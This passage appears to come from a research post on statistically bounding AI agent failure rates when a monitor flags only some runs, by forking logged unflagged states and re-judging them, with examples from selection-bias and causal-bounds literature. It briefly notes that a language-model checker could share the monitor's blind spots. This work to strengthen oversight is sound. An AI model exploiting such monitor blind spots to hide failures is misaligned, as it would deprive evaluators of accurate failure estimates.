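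Facts about the whole population can narrow bounds with less risk. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses response rates and population averages to do this, and obtains informative bounds for UK Biobank, a health study with very unrepresentative volunteers. Evaluators with a complete log know the exact mix of tasks and run lengths, so they can rule out any weighting of the forks that contradicts it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes narrowing bounds on missing customer ratings by having a language model read the chat transcripts, while allowing for noise in its readings. A model could also read unflagged runs, but this would be risky if it missed the same things as the monitor.

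Bounds are most useful when they accompany a reassuring result. *On the Use of Nonparametric Bounds for Causal Effects* discusses a trial that found no significant protection from a recommendation to wear masks. Because some outcomes were missing and not everyone followed the recommendation, the bounds were too wide to rule out even a moderate benefit from wearing a mask. Similarly, if evaluators fork only a few kinds of state and report that an agent "showed no failures", the report needs bounds showing how high the failure rate could still be.

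The objection is therefore a good reason to collect more evidence rather than to leave out the bounds. In the running example, forking 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged states and finding seven failures lowers the upper limit on the overall failure rate from 98.3% to about 0.6%. That limit still depends on a complete log, faithful restoration and a judge that detects the failures.
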